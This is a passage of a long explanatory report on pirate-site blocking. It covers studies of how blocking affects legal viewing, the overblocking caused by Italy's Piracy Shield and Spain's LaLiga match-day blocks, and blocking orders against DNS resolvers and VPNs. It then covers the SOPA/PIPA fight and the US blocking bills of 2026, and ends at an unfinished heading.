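Danaher, Smith, Telang and Liron Sivan later used the British method to study much larger blocks in India and Brazil. The numbers of blocked sites come from TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, and the increases among people who had used the blocked sites from Marcus and colleagues.

| Block | Sites | Rise in legal use, overall | Rise among earlier users of the blocked sites |
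|---|---|---|---|
| India, December 2019 | 380 | 8.1% | 48.3% |
| India, September 2020 | 173 | 3.1% | 53.6% |
| Brazil, July 2021 | 174 | 5.2% | 9.1% |

The 7 to 12% rise in Britain covers only people who had used the blocked sites, so it is not directly comparable to the overall figures, which look similar. Across the whole British panel, the same extra visits would amount to a rise of only about 2 to 3%. The effect on earlier users was therefore much larger in India than in Britain, and about the same in Brazil as in Britain.

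Legal visits in India rose modestly overall because few people in the panel had used the blocked sites. If those people made all the extra legal visits, they would have accounted for about 17% of legal visits before the first Indian block, 6% before the second and 57% before the Brazilian one.

The researchers found no significant shift to other piracy sites in India, but they found one in Brazil, where legal use also rose. Blocking many sites evidently does not always keep users from switching to unblocked ones.

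### Four countries in Southeast Asia

*When Does Website Blocking Actually Work?* (Herps, Watters and colleagues, 2025) compared piracy in Indonesia, Vietnam, Malaysia and Singapore. Government agencies in Indonesia and Vietnam can order blocks without a court, while Malaysia and Singapore use more formal procedures. The study measured piracy as a share of traffic to the 10,000 most popular websites in each country, using data collected every two weeks from April 2020 to April 2022.

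| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Vietnam | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out a block | Under 24 hours | 48–96 hours | 2–5 days | Several months |
| Sites blocked | 520 | 410 | 380 | 243 |
| Fall in traffic to blocked sites | 72% | 60% | 55% | 38% |
| Fall in all piracy traffic | 58.8% | 53.6% | 49.6% | 9.5% |
| Change in legal traffic | +15% | +8% | Negligible | Negligible |

Herps and colleagues conclude that speed and constant updating make blocking effective, but the number of blocked sites explains their results equally well. Across the four countries, the more sites a country blocked, the more its piracy fell. Four countries are too few to tell whether Singapore did badly because its courts were slow or because it blocked fewer sites.

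The comparison with countries that did not block is also weak. The researchers chose Thailand and the Philippines as controls, but they report average levels of piracy there and no percentage changes, so we can't subtract the change that would have happened without blocking. The study began during the first pandemic lockdowns, when people everywhere had unusual amounts of time to watch films, and piracy could have fallen later anyway. Malaysia's average level of piracy was slightly higher than that of the Philippines, at 2.7% of the measured traffic against 2.6%.

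The study covers a longer period than the others. Piracy kept falling in Indonesia, where the government kept blocking new addresses, but levelled off in Malaysia and Vietnam. In Singapore, some blocked sites regained traffic within weeks. A block's effect probably lasts only if many more blocks follow.

### How long does the effect last?

The British researchers followed users for only three months after each block. The increase in legal use lasted that long after the 2013 and 2014 blocks, but they acknowledge it could fade as people find other piracy sites and learn to trust them. Danaher told TorrentFreak that longer studies are difficult because people leave the panel and the sample shrinks quickly.

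The duration makes a large difference to the benefit. If the initial effect is *E* and it halves every *h* months, the average effect over *T* months is

average = E × h × (1 − 2^(−T/h)) / (T × ln 2)

Suppose a block initially raises legal use by 10%. If the effect halves every three months, the average over a two-year order is 1.8%. If it halves once a year, the average is 5.4%. Three months after the block, the effect would be 5% in the first case and 8.4% in the second. The British estimates are too imprecise to distinguish reliably between the two.

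Marcus and colleagues reviewed the research in 2026 for CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, and found no reliable estimate of how long the effects last. They advise policymakers not to assume any particular rate of decline. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but their summary also calls the effects "limited and short-lived", which goes too far because nobody has measured the duration well.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of blocking fade. Poort and colleagues wrote that the effects of legal action against file sharing typically disappear after about six months, and TorrentFreak mentions an Italian study of more than two dozen sites that also found a relapse. But BitTorrent traffic showed no noticeable rebound in the probable Portuguese case, and piracy in Indonesia continued to fall for two years. The differences may depend on how often the authorities update their blocklists, in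 which case a single estimate of blocking's effect would be misleading.

### The people and money behind the studies

Each method misses some piracy. A provider's records could not show visits to blocked sites through a VPN. The British software could, because it ran on the user's own PC, but it did not record what the same person watched on a phone or a television, including most IPTV. People who agree to have their browsing recorded may also be less committed to piracy than those who refuse. The British study's measure of legal consumption left out DVDs, individual film purchases and free services with advertisements, so it could have missed some of the benefit of blocking.

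Many of the researchers or their institutions have received money from companies with an interest in the result. The British, Indian and Brazilian studies came from a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, recently about $1 million a year. Danaher also advises entertainment companies. The researchers say the association has no control over their work, and they did publish their finding that the Pirate Bay block failed. In Southeast Asia, the Coalition Against Piracy, an industry group, supplied the blocking records, and the Premier League paid Herps a salary during the study.

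The CEPS review also has an interested sponsor, the VPN company Nord Security. Site blocking can bring VPN companies customers, but they also have a reason to oppose it, because governments have begun ordering them to block sites. Readers can accept the review's finding on duration without trusting its sponsor, because Danaher and colleagues admit the same gap in their own work.

### The case that supporters make

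ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, argues that the early fears about blocking have not come true. In 2022 it counted 33 countries that had allowed such orders since the American proposals of a decade earlier, and said the internet had continued to flourish. ITIF (2024) calls blocking the global norm and cites the Indian and Brazilian results as evidence that it moves people to legal services. In the same article, ITIF reports that piracy in India had risen by 80% in a year. Piracy might have grown even faster without the blocks, but they did not bring it under control.

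Supporters can also point to a 2024 study for the Digital Citizens Alliance, cited by Marcus and colleagues, in which traffic to blocked sites in Britain fell by 89%. Like the 68.7% fall in Australia, this figure covers only visits to the blocked sites. Press reports say that illegal sports streams in Britain have more than doubled in the past three years.

Another argument is that the alternatives have not done enough either. ITIF's *Blocking Access to Foreign Pirate Sites* (2025) reports that pirate sites still account for between 0.2% and 3% of advertisement requests, despite voluntary efforts to keep advertisements off them. In a review for the US Patent and Trademark Office, Danaher, Smith and Telang found that no improvement in legal services had reduced piracy by more than 25%, and they recommended combining better services with enforcement.

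In 2019, Poort and João Pedro Quintais instead attributed the decline in piracy mainly to affordable legal content and considered repressive measures misguided. The blocking studies support a position between these two views. Blocking many sites appears to have moved some people to legal services for at least a few months, but mostly where those services were already good enough to attract them.

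## Extending blocks to live events, DNS resolvers and VPNs

A pirated stream of a football match loses most of its value when the match ends, about two hours after kick-off. Sports leagues and broadcasters therefore want internet providers to block pirate streams within minutes, which leaves no time for a judge to look at each address.

Marcus and colleagues describe how blocking orders have changed as a result. A static order lists domain names or IP addresses, and the list stays fixed until the court issues another order. A dynamic order lets the copyright owner add new addresses, usually without going back to court. In live blocking, the owner's staff look for pirate streams during the broadcast and send the addresses to internet providers, which must block them within minutes. Even a brief block can be worthwhile for sport, because someone who misses part of a match has little reason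 to look for it the next day.

Pirates can also quickly move a blocked stream to a new address. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copyright owner finds a stream after 5 minutes, internet providers block it 30 minutes later, and the operator takes 5 minutes to move it. The stream is then available for 35 of every 40 minutes, or about 88% of the time. If providers blocked it 5 minutes after it was found, it would be available for 10 of every 15 minutes, or about 67%. Viewers would miss more of the match if they had trouble finding the new address.

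### Italy's 30-minute rule

Italy's Parliament unanimously approved a live blocking law in July 2023. The communications regulator, AGCOM, applies it through an online platform called Piracy Shield, which began operating in February 2024. According to *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, an authorised copyright owner submits the domain names or IP addresses of a stream, with evidence that it is illegal. The block then goes out to internet providers automatically, and they have 30 minutes to carry it out. Neither AGCOM nor the providers check the evidence first, although EuroISPA's *Piracy Shield* (2025), a statement by a European association of internet providers, describes AGCOM as the body that orders the block. The law makes the copyright owner responsible for the accuracy of the request.

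At first, the owner of a wrongly blocked site had no way to request unblocking. An amendment in October 2024 created a procedure with a five-day limit, in which the owner must show that nothing illegal is happening at the address. But AGCOM does not publish the blocklist, and it has reportedly refused several requests from Italians to see it. Since 2025 people have been able to look up one address at a time on its website, which helps only those who already suspect a block.

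The amendment also allowed AGCOM to block addresses used "predominantly" for illegal activity, but did not define the word. In March 2025 AGCOM extended the system from football to live broadcasts of films and television series.

Internet providers challenged AGCOM's rules before the launch, but the regional administrative court in Lazio rejected their case in January 2024. *Poteri pubblici e privati nella tutela del diritto d’autore online* (Lorusso, 2024) relates that ruling to earlier Italian case law on automated decisions by public bodies.

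### Lawful sites on the Italian blocklist

Within a month of its launch, Piracy Shield blocked an IP address belonging to Cloudflare, an American company that runs a large content delivery network. More than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy.

On the evening of 19 October 2024, a copyright owner reported a Google subdomain that Google Drive and YouTube rely on. Internet providers blocked it, and both services stopped working in Italy for several hours. Some DNS resolvers had stored the false answer, so the disruption continued the next day. The block targeted a domain name, so avoiding IP address blocking would not have prevented the outage. AGCOM commissioner Elisa Giomi publicly called for the platform's suspension after these errors.

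Sommese and colleagues needed the secret blocklist to find less obvious mistakes. They found a leaked copy on GitHub, a code-sharing website, where the publisher described it as random data. They checked its entries against lookup pages run by AGCOM and Infotech, an Italian internet provider, and concluded that it was genuine. By 4 June 2025, it contained 10,918 IP addresses, nearly all still blocked, and about 42,700 domain names, fewer than half of them still blocked. AGCOM had probably unblocked many of the older names because the platform could initially hold only 18,000.

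The researchers then searched large collections of DNS records for other domains that depended on the blocked addresses and names. They found 7,114, of which 1,931 responded to a web request. They checked these by hand and classified 617 as related to streaming and 510 as unrelated, but could not classify the other 804. The 510 are the confirmed cases of unrelated sites affected by the blocking. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025), a summary of the research, reports 6,712 fully blocked domains, but that figure includes streaming sites and domains without a working website.

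About 1.2% of the IP addresses on the list, 131 in all, accounted for 508 of the 510 sites. The sites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Only nine were Italian, and most of the others were in English, French or Spanish, so many probably lost few visitors.

Some blocks caused problems only after the pirates had left, because hosting companies reassign IP addresses to new customers and the Italian blocks have no expiry date. The researchers found 451 blocked addresses that their owners had since leased out. In one case, a Portuguese hosting company had rented an address that Piracy Shield blocked in February 2024. For 16 days that May, 325 domains depended on the address for part of their DNS service, and some also used it for email and web hosting. The company noticed that email to Italian customers was failing and, without knowing why, asked for a new address.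 Domains affected by the blocks stayed affected for about 320 days on average.

AGCOM commissioner Massimiliano Capitanio defended the blocks as targeted and proportionate, telling Il Sole 24 Ore that about 60,000 blocking orders had led to only two complaints. He said AGCOM rejected one and the other ended in a penalty against someone involved in piracy. But the small number of complaints is weak evidence that the blocks are accurate, because the blocklist is secret and most of the lawful sites known to be affected are abroad. The Portuguese company, for example, could not complain because it did not know it was blocked.

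### Spain's match-day blocks

Spain introduced live blocking through a court order. Commercial Court No. 6 in Barcelona issued it in December 2024 at the request of LaLiga, the country's top football league, and the audiovisual division of Telefónica, a large internet provider that also broadcasts matches. The order let them have IP addresses blocked during games, and internet providers began blocking in February 2025. In March, LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, said about 3,000 addresses were being blocked every weekend.

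News Media Coalition's *Spain’s Football League Deploys Court-Ordered IP Blocks to Combat Piracy* reports that no internet provider opposed the application for the order and that all the major providers sell LaLiga television packages. These companies had a commercial reason to welcome the order, and Telefónica both requested it and had to carry it out. The order does not require LaLiga to distinguish pirate sites from lawful ones at the same IP address, and nobody independent checks the addresses LaLiga adds. Cloudflare challenged the measures and lost.

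The most detailed measurements come from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit whose volunteers run an app that tests access to websites. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* compares results from Spain between January and June 2026 with those from a computer in Frankfurt. The researchers counted an address as blocked on a network if more than 90% of attempts to reach it from that network failed within an hour, while fewer than 1% failed from Frankfurt. They also counted connections that received a false security certificate, which showed that someone had intercepted them. They then looked up 9.2 million domain names to see which used the blocked addresses.

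The researchers found that the blocks had affected 554,507 domains at least once, or about 6% of those tested. Blocking 4 to 20 addresses often affected more than 400,000 domains within an hour. The affected domains included those of several national chapters of Amnesty International, UNICEF and the Australian Senate.

A single address belonging to Squarespace, a website-hosting company, served 18,592 of these domains. When someone visits one of them, the browser connects to the shared address and sends the site's name, which Squarespace's server uses to return the right site. An internet provider that blocks the address stops the connection before the server receives that name. If one of those domains had been showing a pirated match, the block would also have cut off the other 18,591.

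The damage from blocking an address depends heavily on how widely the hosting company shares it among customers. On Amazon's main network, 4,286 blocked addresses served only 11,647 affected domains, because Amazon gives many customers their own addresses. Cloudflare shares addresses much more widely, and its main network accounted for 90% of the affected domains.

Cloudflare also sponsored part of OONI's work, although OONI says it did the research independently and has published its data. The total includes the pirate sites that LaLiga meant to block and domains for which only some addresses were blocked. It does not measure how many people in Spain tried to visit each site. But the volunteers tested only some addresses, so OONI probably missed many blocks.

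The Italian and Spanish totals measure different things, as the table shows.

| | Italy: Sommese and colleagues | Spain: OONI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Blocklist from February 2024 to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
| Blocked IP addresses | 10,918 | 7,441 |
| Domains affected | 7,114, on one date | 554,507, at any time |
| Confirmed by hand as unrelated to streaming | 510 | Not counted |
| Usual duration | Months | The length of the match |

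Spain's blocks affect far more domains, but most providers lift them soon after the match ends. Even short interruptions can matter. During a parliamentary debate, the politician Inés Granollers said that a public transport service goes offline at every match and that an app for locating a relative with dementia loses its connection. On 29 April 2026 a parliamentary committee voted for limits on indiscriminate IP blocking, but the vote did not change the law. The government says the matter is for the courts.

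### Orders to DNS resolvers and VPNs

Blocks by internet providers do not stop a viewer who switches to another DNS resolver or uses a VPN, so copyright owners have asked courts and regulators to make those services block sites too. The French orders began in 2024, when a Paris court, at the request of the broadcaster Canal+, ordered Google, Cloudflare and Cisco to block more than 100 sports piracy domains on their public DNS resolvers. Cisco responded by withdrawing its resolver, OpenDNS, from France. In 2025 the court ordered five VPN companies, including NordVPN and Proton VPN, to block about 200 domains. The orders rest on a French sports law that allows proportionate measures against anyone who can help stop the piracy.

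Italy's 2024 amendment also covers DNS and VPN providers, wherever they are based. Google's public resolver was the only such service that Sommese and colleagues knew to be complying when they wrote their study. In February 2025 AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to block more than 15,000 domains and IP addresses, according to heise online's *Cloudflare record fine*. Cloudflare refused, and on 29 December AGCOM fined it more than €14.2 million. The dispute was over the company's public DNS resolver, according to TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*.

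Cloudflare appealed on 8 March 2026. *Standing up for the open Internet*, a post by Nemeroff and Terrell on the company's blog, argues that Italian law limits the fine to 2% of revenue in Italy, or about €140,000, and that AGCOM wrongly used worldwide revenue. It also objects that private companies choose what to block without a judge's approval, and cites a June 2025 letter in which the European Commission criticised the lack of oversight. In December 2025 an Italian court had ordered AGCOM to show Cloudflare the records behind the blocking orders. AGCOM offered to let the company inspect some of them under supervision in Naples.

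The Lazio court rejected Cloudflare's case in full and upheld the fine. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* dates the judgment to 24 June 2026, while Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* gives 17 July. Cloudflare has announced a further appeal.

In February 2026 Spanish courts ordered NordVPN and Proton VPN to stop users in Spain from reaching 16 websites accused of streaming LaLiga matches. Both companies said nobody had told them about the proceedings before the public announcement. Proton called the orders "simply unworkable", because many of the sites' addresses also serve lawful sites. Proton reported that demand for its VPN in Spain rose as much as 200% above normal during match blocks. People who installed a VPN to reach a lawful site could also use it to watch a pirate stream.

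Marcus and colleagues describe another difficulty with orders to worldwide services. An internet provider serves customers in one country, but a public resolver or content delivery network uses the same system in many countries and has no built-in way to limit a block to one of them. The company has to build a way to do that, block the site everywhere, or leave the country, as Cisco did.

### How courts judge proportionality

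The EU Court of Justice set the basic rule in *UPC Telekabel Wien* in 2014. According to *DNS blocking in practice*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, a court can order an internet provider to block a site if the measure is proportionate and does not unduly restrict lawful use of the internet. The Paris court accepted that people could get around a DNS block but did not think this made the block ineffective.

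In a German case from April 2026, the Cologne Regional Court applied the test to livetv. The streaming company DAZN and the German football league wanted to block the site, which they called Germany's largest illegal sports streaming site. Under German law, they first had to show that they had tried to act against its operator and host, or that trying would be pointless. An analysis of a sample estimated that 85% to 97% of the site's relevant content was unlawful. The court found a DNS block proportionate, and internet providers carried it out just before a Champions League semi-final. Within days the site was back under another domain name.

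The Cologne judges knew which site would be blocked, so they could weigh what they would be blocking. The Barcelona court could not do this for addresses that LaLiga would find months later, and its order does not assign that task to anyone else.

Once resolvers can block sites for one purpose, governments can use them for others. On 15 July 2026 France's Conseil d'État upheld an order requiring Cloudflare's resolver to block Russian media outlets under EU sanctions. EU DisinfoLab (2026) considers the ruling important because it lets authorities use open-ended blocking orders to enforce sanctions through infrastructure companies.

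### Did sports piracy fall?

FAPAV, the Italian film companies' anti-piracy association, defends the 30-minute rule as protecting the property and jobs of people in the creative industries (*FAPAV*, CinemaItaliano.info). But FAPAV's own survey, produced with the polling company Ipsos, gives little sign that the rule reduced sports piracy in its first year. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* compares the survey's 2023 and 2024 results.

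| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who pirated live sport | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated losses from live sports piracy | €285 million | €350 million |
| All acts of piracy | 319 million | 295 million |
| Pirates who sought a legal option after meeting a block | 45% | 47% |

Estimated losses from sports piracy rose by 23% even though the share of adults who pirated sport did not change, so the increase must reflect something else, such as higher subscription prices or more viewing per person. The increase does not prove that blocking made matters worse, and losses might have risen further without it. The survey also relies on self-reports and has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the blocks caused the 8% fall in all piracy. That fall includes films and software, which Piracy Shield did not target.

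In Germany, internet providers and copyright owners coordinate blocks through an organisation called CUII, which reports that visits to targeted sites have fallen by up to 80%. That figure is a maximum and, like similar figures from Britain and Australia, covers only the targeted sites. LaLiga puts Spanish clubs' annual losses from piracy at €600 million to €700 million, but Sommese and colleagues cite an estimate of about €200 million from the same league, and neither figure measures the effect of blocking.

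The number of blocks is no better as evidence. AGCOM had blocked about 65,000 domain names and 14,000 IP addresses when it announced the Cloudflare fine. By October 2026 the totals had passed 121,000 and 20,000, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). The increase could mean enforcement had improved or pirates were changing addresses more often. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names for which Sommese and colleagues had historical records, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new IP address not on the blocklist.

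The evidence for harm is better than the evidence for benefit because university researchers and OONI measured overblocking directly, while the figures on piracy and losses come from copyright owners or surveys they helped produce.

### Preventing and correcting mistakes

The EU's intellectual property office published advice on live blocking in 2023, which OONI summarises. The office acknowledged that blocking an IP address may be the only practical option when a host refuses to cooperate or a pirate app uses no domain name. But it recommended not blocking addresses known to be used for shared hosting, and lifting each block when the event ends. Spain's providers mostly lift blocks after the event but still block shared addresses, and Italy's system leaves blocks in place for months.

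Software could check whether many domains share an address well within Italy's 30-minute blocking deadline. This would probably have prevented the 2024 Cloudflare block, and a list of essential services that nobody may block could have protected Google Drive. But pirates could deliberately move to shared addresses, knowing that internet providers would not block them. Enforcers would then have to ask the company running the shared service to cut off the individual customer, which it can do much more precisely than an internet provider can.

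Under France's original system, in use since 2022, Arcom staff verified each copyright owner's report before internet providers blocked anything, and every block had a time limit. Sommese and colleagues think the time limit probably explains why there were few complaints about overblocking. The automatic blocking that the French Parliament approved in July 2026 leaves much less time for verification.

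Checks before blocking cannot catch an address that changes hands afterwards, as happened to the Portuguese company, but an expiry date on the block can free the address for its new holder. Sommese and colleagues recommend blocking only domain names, and only during the event. They also want AGCOM to notify the owners of blocked addresses and publish the list as soon as a block takes effect. Publication could help viewers find pirate sites, but it would also let hosting companies identify and remove customers who were streaming illegally.

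Marcus and colleagues propose that copyright owners pay for the damage when blocks they request cause overblocking, and News Media Coalition reports that EuroISPA has asked the European Commission for enforceable compensation. Owners would then have a financial reason to check an address before reporting it. Italian law already makes owners responsible for their requests, but a business that loses customers to a secret block may never find out whom to sue.

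## Proposing a blocking law in the United States: SOPA, PIPA and the bills of 2026

The United States has no working equivalent of the British blocking law. In 2011 Congress considered two bills that would have created one, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House of Representatives and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. It shelved both in January 2012 after a huge public protest. In September 2026 members introduced two new blocking bills. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who was a leading opponent of SOPA, is a sponsor of one of them.

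### What SOPA and PIPA would have required

Senator Patrick Leahy introduced PIPA in May 2011, and Representative Lamar Smith introduced SOPA that October. Both bills let the Attorney General ask a federal court for an order against a foreign piracy site and then serve the order on American companies. The table shows what SOPA would have required of those companies, according to *The Stop Online Piracy Act*, an analysis by the civil-liberties group CDT.

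| Company | Duty under SOPA |
|---|---|
| Internet provider | Prevent access to the site, including by making its DNS resolver withhold the address |
| Search engine | Keep the site out of its results |
| Payment firm | Stop payments from US customers to the site |
| Advertising network | Stop placing advertisements on the site, and stop advertising it |

The companies would normally have had five days to comply. According to Mondaq (2011), an internet provider would have had to take only "technically feasible and reasonable measures", and the court would have had to approve serving the order on it.

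Copyright owners could not request these blocking orders themselves, but both bills let them act against piracy sites in other ways. Under PIPA, an owner could sue the operator of a piracy site, American or foreign, or sue the domain name itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting*. Under SOPA, an owner could write to a payment firm or advertising network and ask it to cut off a site, without going to court first. If the company ignored the request or the site sent a counter-notice, the owner could sue the site. SOPA would also have protected companies that voluntarily cut off a site they reasonably believed to be infringing.

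### The case for reaching foreign sites

Supporters argued that existing law worked only against sites with a connection to the United States. Between June 2010 and November 2011, U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) seized 350 domain names in a campaign against online piracy and counterfeiting, but it could seize only names registered in the United States. ICE could not act against a site whose operator, server and domain name were all abroad, even if most of the site's visitors were American. A blocking law would apply to the American companies that connected those visitors to the site or handled its income.

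Congress had already tried using intermediaries against illegal gambling sites. Under a 2006 law, regulators required payment systems to identify and block payments to those sites. The precedent was not encouraging, since some members of Congress complained that millions of Americans still gambled online.

Supporters also relied on large estimates of the damage. The U.S. Senate committee report on PIPA cites testimony that piracy had cost the American economy $58 billion in output in 2007. It also cites an estimate of $200 billion to $250 billion a year for counterfeiting, which came from a 2002 FBI press release. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress's auditors considered the overall cost difficult to measure. Even an accurate estimate of total losses would not show how much a blocking law would recover.

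### Objections to particular clauses

Opponents often said the bills would "break the internet". The slogan combined several objections, which concerned different clauses.

The technical objection was to the clause that would have made internet providers interfere with DNS. Engineers were introducing DNSSEC, which attaches a digital signature to a DNS answer so that a computer can check that nobody has altered it. The signature comes from whoever controls the domain, so an internet provider that redirected customers to a warning page would be giving a false answer without a valid signature. A computer that checked signatures would treat this answer like an attack. A Google lawyer also told the House that users might switch to "offshore rogue providers" of DNS to avoid the blocks.

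Temple (2024), in *Chicken Little Was Wrong*, responds that the authorities were already using DNS blocking, and gives ICE's seizures as an example. Temple used to run the U.S. Copyright Office and is now general counsel of the Motion Picture Association, although she wrote the article in a personal capacity. Her example is weak because, in a seizure, the registry that manages the domain changes the official record and can sign the new answer, while an internet provider that contradicts the official record can't sign its answer.

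In December 2011 Smith responded to the technical objection with an amendment that removed any suggestion that providers had to redirect users, and excused them from an order that would "impair the security or integrity of the system". This was an improvement, because a resolver undermines the signatures when it returns a false address but produces only an error when it returns none.

The due process objection mainly concerned SOPA's procedure for payment firms and advertising networks. A site could have lost its income because of a letter from a copyright owner, before any judge had seen the evidence. The site could have sent a counter-notice, but the payment firm, like a host that receives a takedown notice, would have had little reason to side with it.

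The free speech objection was partly about definitions. PIPA applied to foreign sites that "enable" or "facilitate" infringement, words that could describe a discussion forum where some users post links to pirated films. The objection was also about DNS blocking, which affects a whole domain, even though SOPA allowed an order to cover only part of a site. A group of internet engineers warned in an open letter that the bills would cause "entire domains to vanish from the Web".

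Some of the campaigning was much less careful. SOPA and a separate Senate bill would both have increased the penalties for illegal streaming. Campaigners against the Senate bill suggested it could make the singer Justin Bieber a felon for posting videos, but Temple points out that it applied only to people who infringed wilfully and for commercial advantage.

### The protest of January 2012

On 14 January 2012 the White House, responding to online petitions, said it would not support a bill that reduced freedom of expression, increased cybersecurity risks or undermined the global internet. Temple says SOPA's sponsors had met the main technical objection by the time of the protest by removing the DNS blocking provisions, but the bill still failed.

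On 18 January more than 115,000 websites, including Wikipedia and Reddit, joined a blackout to show their visitors what they thought the bills would do. People sent Congress a million emails, which briefly brought down the Senate's website, and more than seven million signed a petition organised by Google. Temple cites news organisations' counts of where members of Congress stood:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
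|---|---|---|
| Before the protest | 80 | 31 |
| One day after | 63 | More than 100 |
| Two days after | 55 | 205 |

The bills gained 174 opponents in this period, far more than the number of supporters they started with, so most of the new opponents must have been members of Congress who had not taken a public position and were now hearing from a great many voters on one side.

On 20 January Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, postponed a procedural vote on PIPA scheduled for the following Tuesday. Smith postponed the House committee's work on SOPA until there was "wider agreement on a solution". Neither bill advanced after that. Leahy said the senators who had forced the delay would come to see it as a "knee-jerk reaction".

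Some members of Congress had proposed a narrower alternative, the OPEN Act. The International Trade Commission, a federal agency, would have investigated foreign sites, and copyright owners could have used its orders to cut off a site's payments and advertising. The bill did not require anyone to block a site or remove it from search results. It did not become law either, so after the protest the United States also lacked this less controversial way to target the sites' income.

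### What copyright owners did without a law

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigned against SOPA, says the companies behind the American bills, including the film studios, then pushed for blocking laws in other countries. Temple told the House in testimony that more than 40 countries had adopted such laws and had blocked over 90,000 domains used by 27,000 sites. That is more than three domains per site, which suggests that the sites often move or open extra addresses.

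In the United States, copyright owners tried the alert agreement and the lawsuits against internet providers. They also asked courts for blocking orders in individual cases and, according to EFF, often won them. A federal court's injunction can bind people who are in "active concert or participation" with the defendant. Temple notes that Google and other technology companies have used this rule to get intermediaries to disable the domains and servers behind botnets (networks of hijacked computers). In 2017 a federal court in Virginia ordered internet providers and search engines acting in concert with Sci-Hub, a site that offers pirated journal articles, to stop helping people reach it.

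Such orders are a poor substitute for a blocking law because the copyright owner has to sue each site, and an internet provider can argue that carrying a customer's traffic does not make it the site's partner. Mohr (2026) says in *Written Testimony of Christopher A. Mohr* that American copyright owners still have no targeted court remedy against foreign piracy sites. He runs a software industry association that represents both copyright owners and internet companies and takes no position on the blocking bills.

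Since 1998, section 512(j) of the US copyright statute has allowed a court to order an internet provider to take reasonable steps to block a specific foreign site. Mohr says nobody has used it successfully and that copyright owners widely consider it useless. One probable reason is that section 512 limits what a court can do to a provider that is liable for infringement, but does not make anyone liable. An owner may therefore need a valid claim against the provider before asking for the block, and the *Cox* ruling made such a claim much harder to bring.

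Criminal law has not solved the problem either. In 2022, the Justice Department announced charges against the alleged operators of Z-Library, a large pirate library. The authorities repeatedly seized its domains, but the site came back under other names. Mohr says some copyright owners spend $1 million or more a year pursuing sites like this.

### The two bills of September 2026

Lofgren returned to the subject in January 2025 with the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act (FADPA). That summer four senators, led by Thom Tillis, released a similar draft, the Block BEARD Act. Lofgren and Tillis then merged their proposals into the DEFEND IP Act, which they introduced on 24 September 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, Darrell Issa, who chairs the House subcommittee on intellectual property, had introduced the American Copyright Protection Act (H.R. 10364).

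Under both bills, a copyright owner first asks a federal court to designate a foreign site as a piracy site, then asks for an order requiring named companies to block it. The table compares the bills using Van der Sar's *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers* and *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries*.

| | DEFEND IP Act | American Copyright Protection Act |
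|---|---|---|
| Internet providers | At least 50,000 subscribers | At least 100,000 monthly US users |
| DNS resolvers | Public resolvers with annual revenue over $100 million | At least 100,000 monthly US users |
| VPNs | Exempt, if the company provides nothing else | At least 100,000 monthly US users |
| Blocking method | The company chooses | The company chooses |
| Live events | An owner can seek an order before the event | The court can shorten any deadline |
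| Site blocked by mistake | Can ask the court to change the order | Can claim up to $250,000 |

Under the DEFEND IP Act, the owner must prove that the site is primarily designed for piracy, that it has no other commercially significant purpose, or that its operator deliberately markets it for piracy. This test resembles the one the Supreme Court applied to Cox, but it applies to the site rather than the internet provider. It is also much narrower than PIPA's "enables or facilitates" standard.

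The operator has 20 days to respond, although the court can issue an order without waiting. A blocking order lasts a year, and the copyright owner can ask the court to renew it or to add the site's new addresses. Internet providers that comply in good faith are immune from liability and can ask the owner to pay part of their costs.

Issa's bill gives companies 14 to 30 days to block a site, or less for live sport and for films and programmes that leak within 24 hours of their American release. Companies must prevent access "from the United States", but it is unclear how this applies to VPNs. A VPN company could block the site on its American servers, but then someone in the United States could still reach it through a server in Toronto, while someone in Canada connected through New York could not. It could instead block everyone who connects from an American IP address, whichever server they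 use.

The DEFEND IP Act excludes companies that "exclusively" provide VPNs, but does not specify whether it covers VPN providers that also sell other services. It also exempts resolvers that handle only encrypted requests, which probably does not help Google or Cloudflare, because their resolvers accept unencrypted requests too.

*Oh Look, a New Censorship Tool*, a critique by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, discusses what blocking would cost smaller internet providers. Some earlier proposals exempted providers with less than 1% of the American broadband market, which would have left about 30 companies to do the blocking. The DEFEND IP Act sets a far lower threshold of 50,000 subscribers, which would include many regional providers.

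Under either bill, a judge may still hear only one side. The operator of a foreign pirate site is unlikely to appear in an American court, and an internet provider with immunity has little reason to defend the site. The draft *Block BEARD Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) let the judge appoint an independent expert, known as a special master, when the operator did not appear. It also let an operator avoid designation by accepting the court's authority, posting a bond and stopping the infringement. But it exempted providers from any duty to check the addresses they received from the copyright owner.

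If an owner lists the wrong address, the DEFEND IP Act lets the affected business have the order corrected but gives it no payment for lost sales, which it also can't recover from a provider that acted in good faith. Issa's 2025 draft offered the $250,000 to outsiders whose sites were blocked because of an owner's error, according to Van der Sar's *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*. That payment would give owners a financial reason to check their lists, although a hosting company with thousands of affected customers could lose far more.

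More than a dozen organisations support the DEFEND IP Act, including the trade associations of the film studios and record labels. By late September the Senate version was with the Judiciary Committee. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Issa is retiring and Tillis did not seek re-election, so other members would have to reintroduce the bills.

### Why Lofgren changed sides

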